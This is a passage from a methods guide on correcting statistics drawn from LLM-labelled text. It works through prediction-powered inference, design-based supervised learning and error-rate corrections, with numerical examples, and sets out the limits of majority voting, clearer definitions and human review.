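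Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among models and a few rewordings of the prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where there was no real effect, Baumann and colleagues found a combination that produced a false one. Researchers should choose the model and prompt before they see the results, and report every combination they tried.

### Correcting a share with a checked sample

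A small human-labelled sample can correct the figures calculated from LLM labels. Suppose an LLM labels 20,000 documents and puts 30 percent of them in a topic. People and the LLM then both label a further random sample of 400.

| | LLM: in the topic | LLM: not in the topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: in the topic | 88 | 8 | 96 (24%) |
| People: not in the topic | 36 | 268 | 304 (76%) |
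| Total | 124 (31%) | 276 (69%) | 400 |

In the sample, the LLM's share is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from the 30 percent gives a corrected share of 23 percent. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls the 7-point correction the rectifier. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

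$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i - f(x_i)\right]$$

Here *f* is the LLM's label (1 if the document is in the topic and 0 if not), *y* is the human label, *N* is 20,000 documents and *n* is 400. The first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.24 − 0.31.

The correction also gives an honest margin of error.

| Method | Share in the topic | 95 percent interval |
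|---|---|---|
| LLM labels only | 30% | 29.4% to 30.6% |
| Human labels only | 24% | 19.8% to 28.2% |
| LLM labels with the correction | 23% | 19.8% to 26.2% |

The first interval is narrow because there are 20,000 labels, but it is centred on the wrong value. Without the LLM, people would have to label about 670 documents instead of 400 to get an interval as narrow as the last one. But if the LLM disagreed with people on more than about 19 percent of documents, the corrected interval would be wider than the one from human labels alone. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a later version of the method that avoids this by giving the LLM's labels less weight when they are less accurate. With a weight of about two thirds, the estimate here would be 23.3 percent, give or take 2.9 points.

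#### Reusing the correction

Subtracting 7 points works only for this collection. Suppose the topic's true share doubles to 48 percent the next year and the LLM's error rates stay the same. The LLM still finds 92 percent of the documents in the topic (88 of 96) and wrongly includes 12 percent of the others (36 of 304), so it reports 50 percent. Subtracting 7 points gives 43 percent, which is 5 points too low.

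*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses these two rates:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

Here *p* is the LLM's share, *a* is the proportion of on-topic documents it finds (0.917), and *b* is the proportion of off-topic documents it wrongly includes (0.118). The formula gives 22.7 percent for the first year and 48 percent for the second. It works only while *a* and *b* stay the same, and a new model version or a new kind of document can change them, so a fresh random sample is safer.

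#### Choosing which documents to check

Design-based supervised learning makes the same kind of correction for each document. If *π* is the probability that people check a document, its corrected value is

$$\tilde{y} = f + \frac{R}{\pi}(y - f)$$

where *R* is 1 if people checked it and 0 if they did not. An unchecked document keeps the LLM's label. Suppose people check 2 percent of documents and find one that the LLM wrongly put in the topic. Its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02, or −49, because it stands in for about 49 similar errors that nobody checked. Single values like this are meaningless, but their average is a sound estimate of the topic's share, and researchers can use them in regressions.

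Documents can have different probabilities of being checked. People could check 20 percent of the documents whose labels changed between runs and 2 percent of the rest, and the formula would allow for the difference. This puts most of the effort into difficult documents without ignoring errors in stable ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both methods: the Python package ppi_py and the R package dsl, which can correct both the outcome and the predictors in a regression.

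Testers usually have to decide in advance how many documents to check, as they do with the number of repeated runs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals remain valid whenever testers stop checking. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that a regression can be more precise if researchers keep the LLM's probability for each category, not just the label it chose.

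#### How well the corrections work

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared both methods with human labels alone. Both generally did better than the human labels and tended to improve as the collection grew. On one misinformation dataset, however, design-based supervised learning did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and the study found no explanation.

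Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic. In their tests, analyses using only 100 human labels found an effect in about 10 percent of cases where none existed. Adding uncorrected LLM labels raised this to between 30 and 40 percent. Corrections brought it back down, but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a small human sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, which the uncorrected labels only hid. When a false discovery would be costly, they recommend using human labels alone.

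Both corrections treat the human labels as true. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adapts the method for human labels that contain errors. Nakamura and colleagues calculate a range for the topic's share when some texts have no single right label. Suppose 40 of the 400 checked documents could reasonably go either way, including 24 of the 96 that people put in the topic. The topic's share of the sample is then between 18 percent, if only the other 72 belong, and 28 percent, if all 40 ambiguous documents belong too. If many documents are ambiguous, the range becomes too wide to be useful, and the definition of the topic needs more work.

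### What each remedy leaves untouched

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over runs | Random slips on borderline texts | Mistakes and biases that recur in every run |
| Majority vote over models | One model's peculiar mistakes | Mistakes that the models share |
| Clearer definitions | Disagreement caused by vague categories | The influence of names, and clear definitions of the wrong thing |
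| Human review of unstable texts | Labels that change between runs | Wrong labels that never change |
| Correction with a random sample | Shares and regression results | Wrong labels on individual documents |

Majority voting makes a model's most frequent label more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is right. With two categories, if a single run has an 80 percent chance of giving the right label, the majority of five runs is right 94 percent of the time. If that chance is 30 percent, the majority is right only 16 percent of the time. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that the majority label over ten runs agreed with people no better than the label from a single run. Pangakis and colleagues report that repeated labels did better than a single label at temperature 0, but do not say by how much.

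The strongest evidence that clearer definitions help comes from Nakamura and colleagues. For one task, labelling whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, they wrote fuller definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Alpha among the three human raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with those raters. Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. The same people labelled the same 100 texts both times, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

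Smaller changes to the instructions improve accuracy less. Pangakis and colleagues revised the instructions once for each task and usually saw only modest gains. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?*, a prompt change that worked on a small, hand-picked set of examples failed on the full dataset. Testers should therefore try a new definition on documents they did not use to write it.

A definition can also become easier to apply because it has drifted from the topic it is meant to capture. Labeller A's rule for billing was to look for the word "charge", which is clear but wrong. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) similarly found that a model's agreement across reworded prompts and its accuracy measure different things.

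In the GPT-4 study, having people correct every text whose label changed would have raised overall accuracy only from about 85.5 to 90 percent. The remaining errors would all have been in texts that GPT-4 labelled the same way every time. A correction based on a random sample would adjust the total for those errors, but it would not fix the individual labels, so a company that opens its "billing" folder to answer customers would still find the wrong messages in it.

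The correction also needs a category that people can apply to each document. Fixed-list labelling meets this requirement, but a list of themes from a single request has no document labels to check. The tester first has to define the themes as categories and have the LLM sort the documents into them. A stored taxonomy needs the same check.
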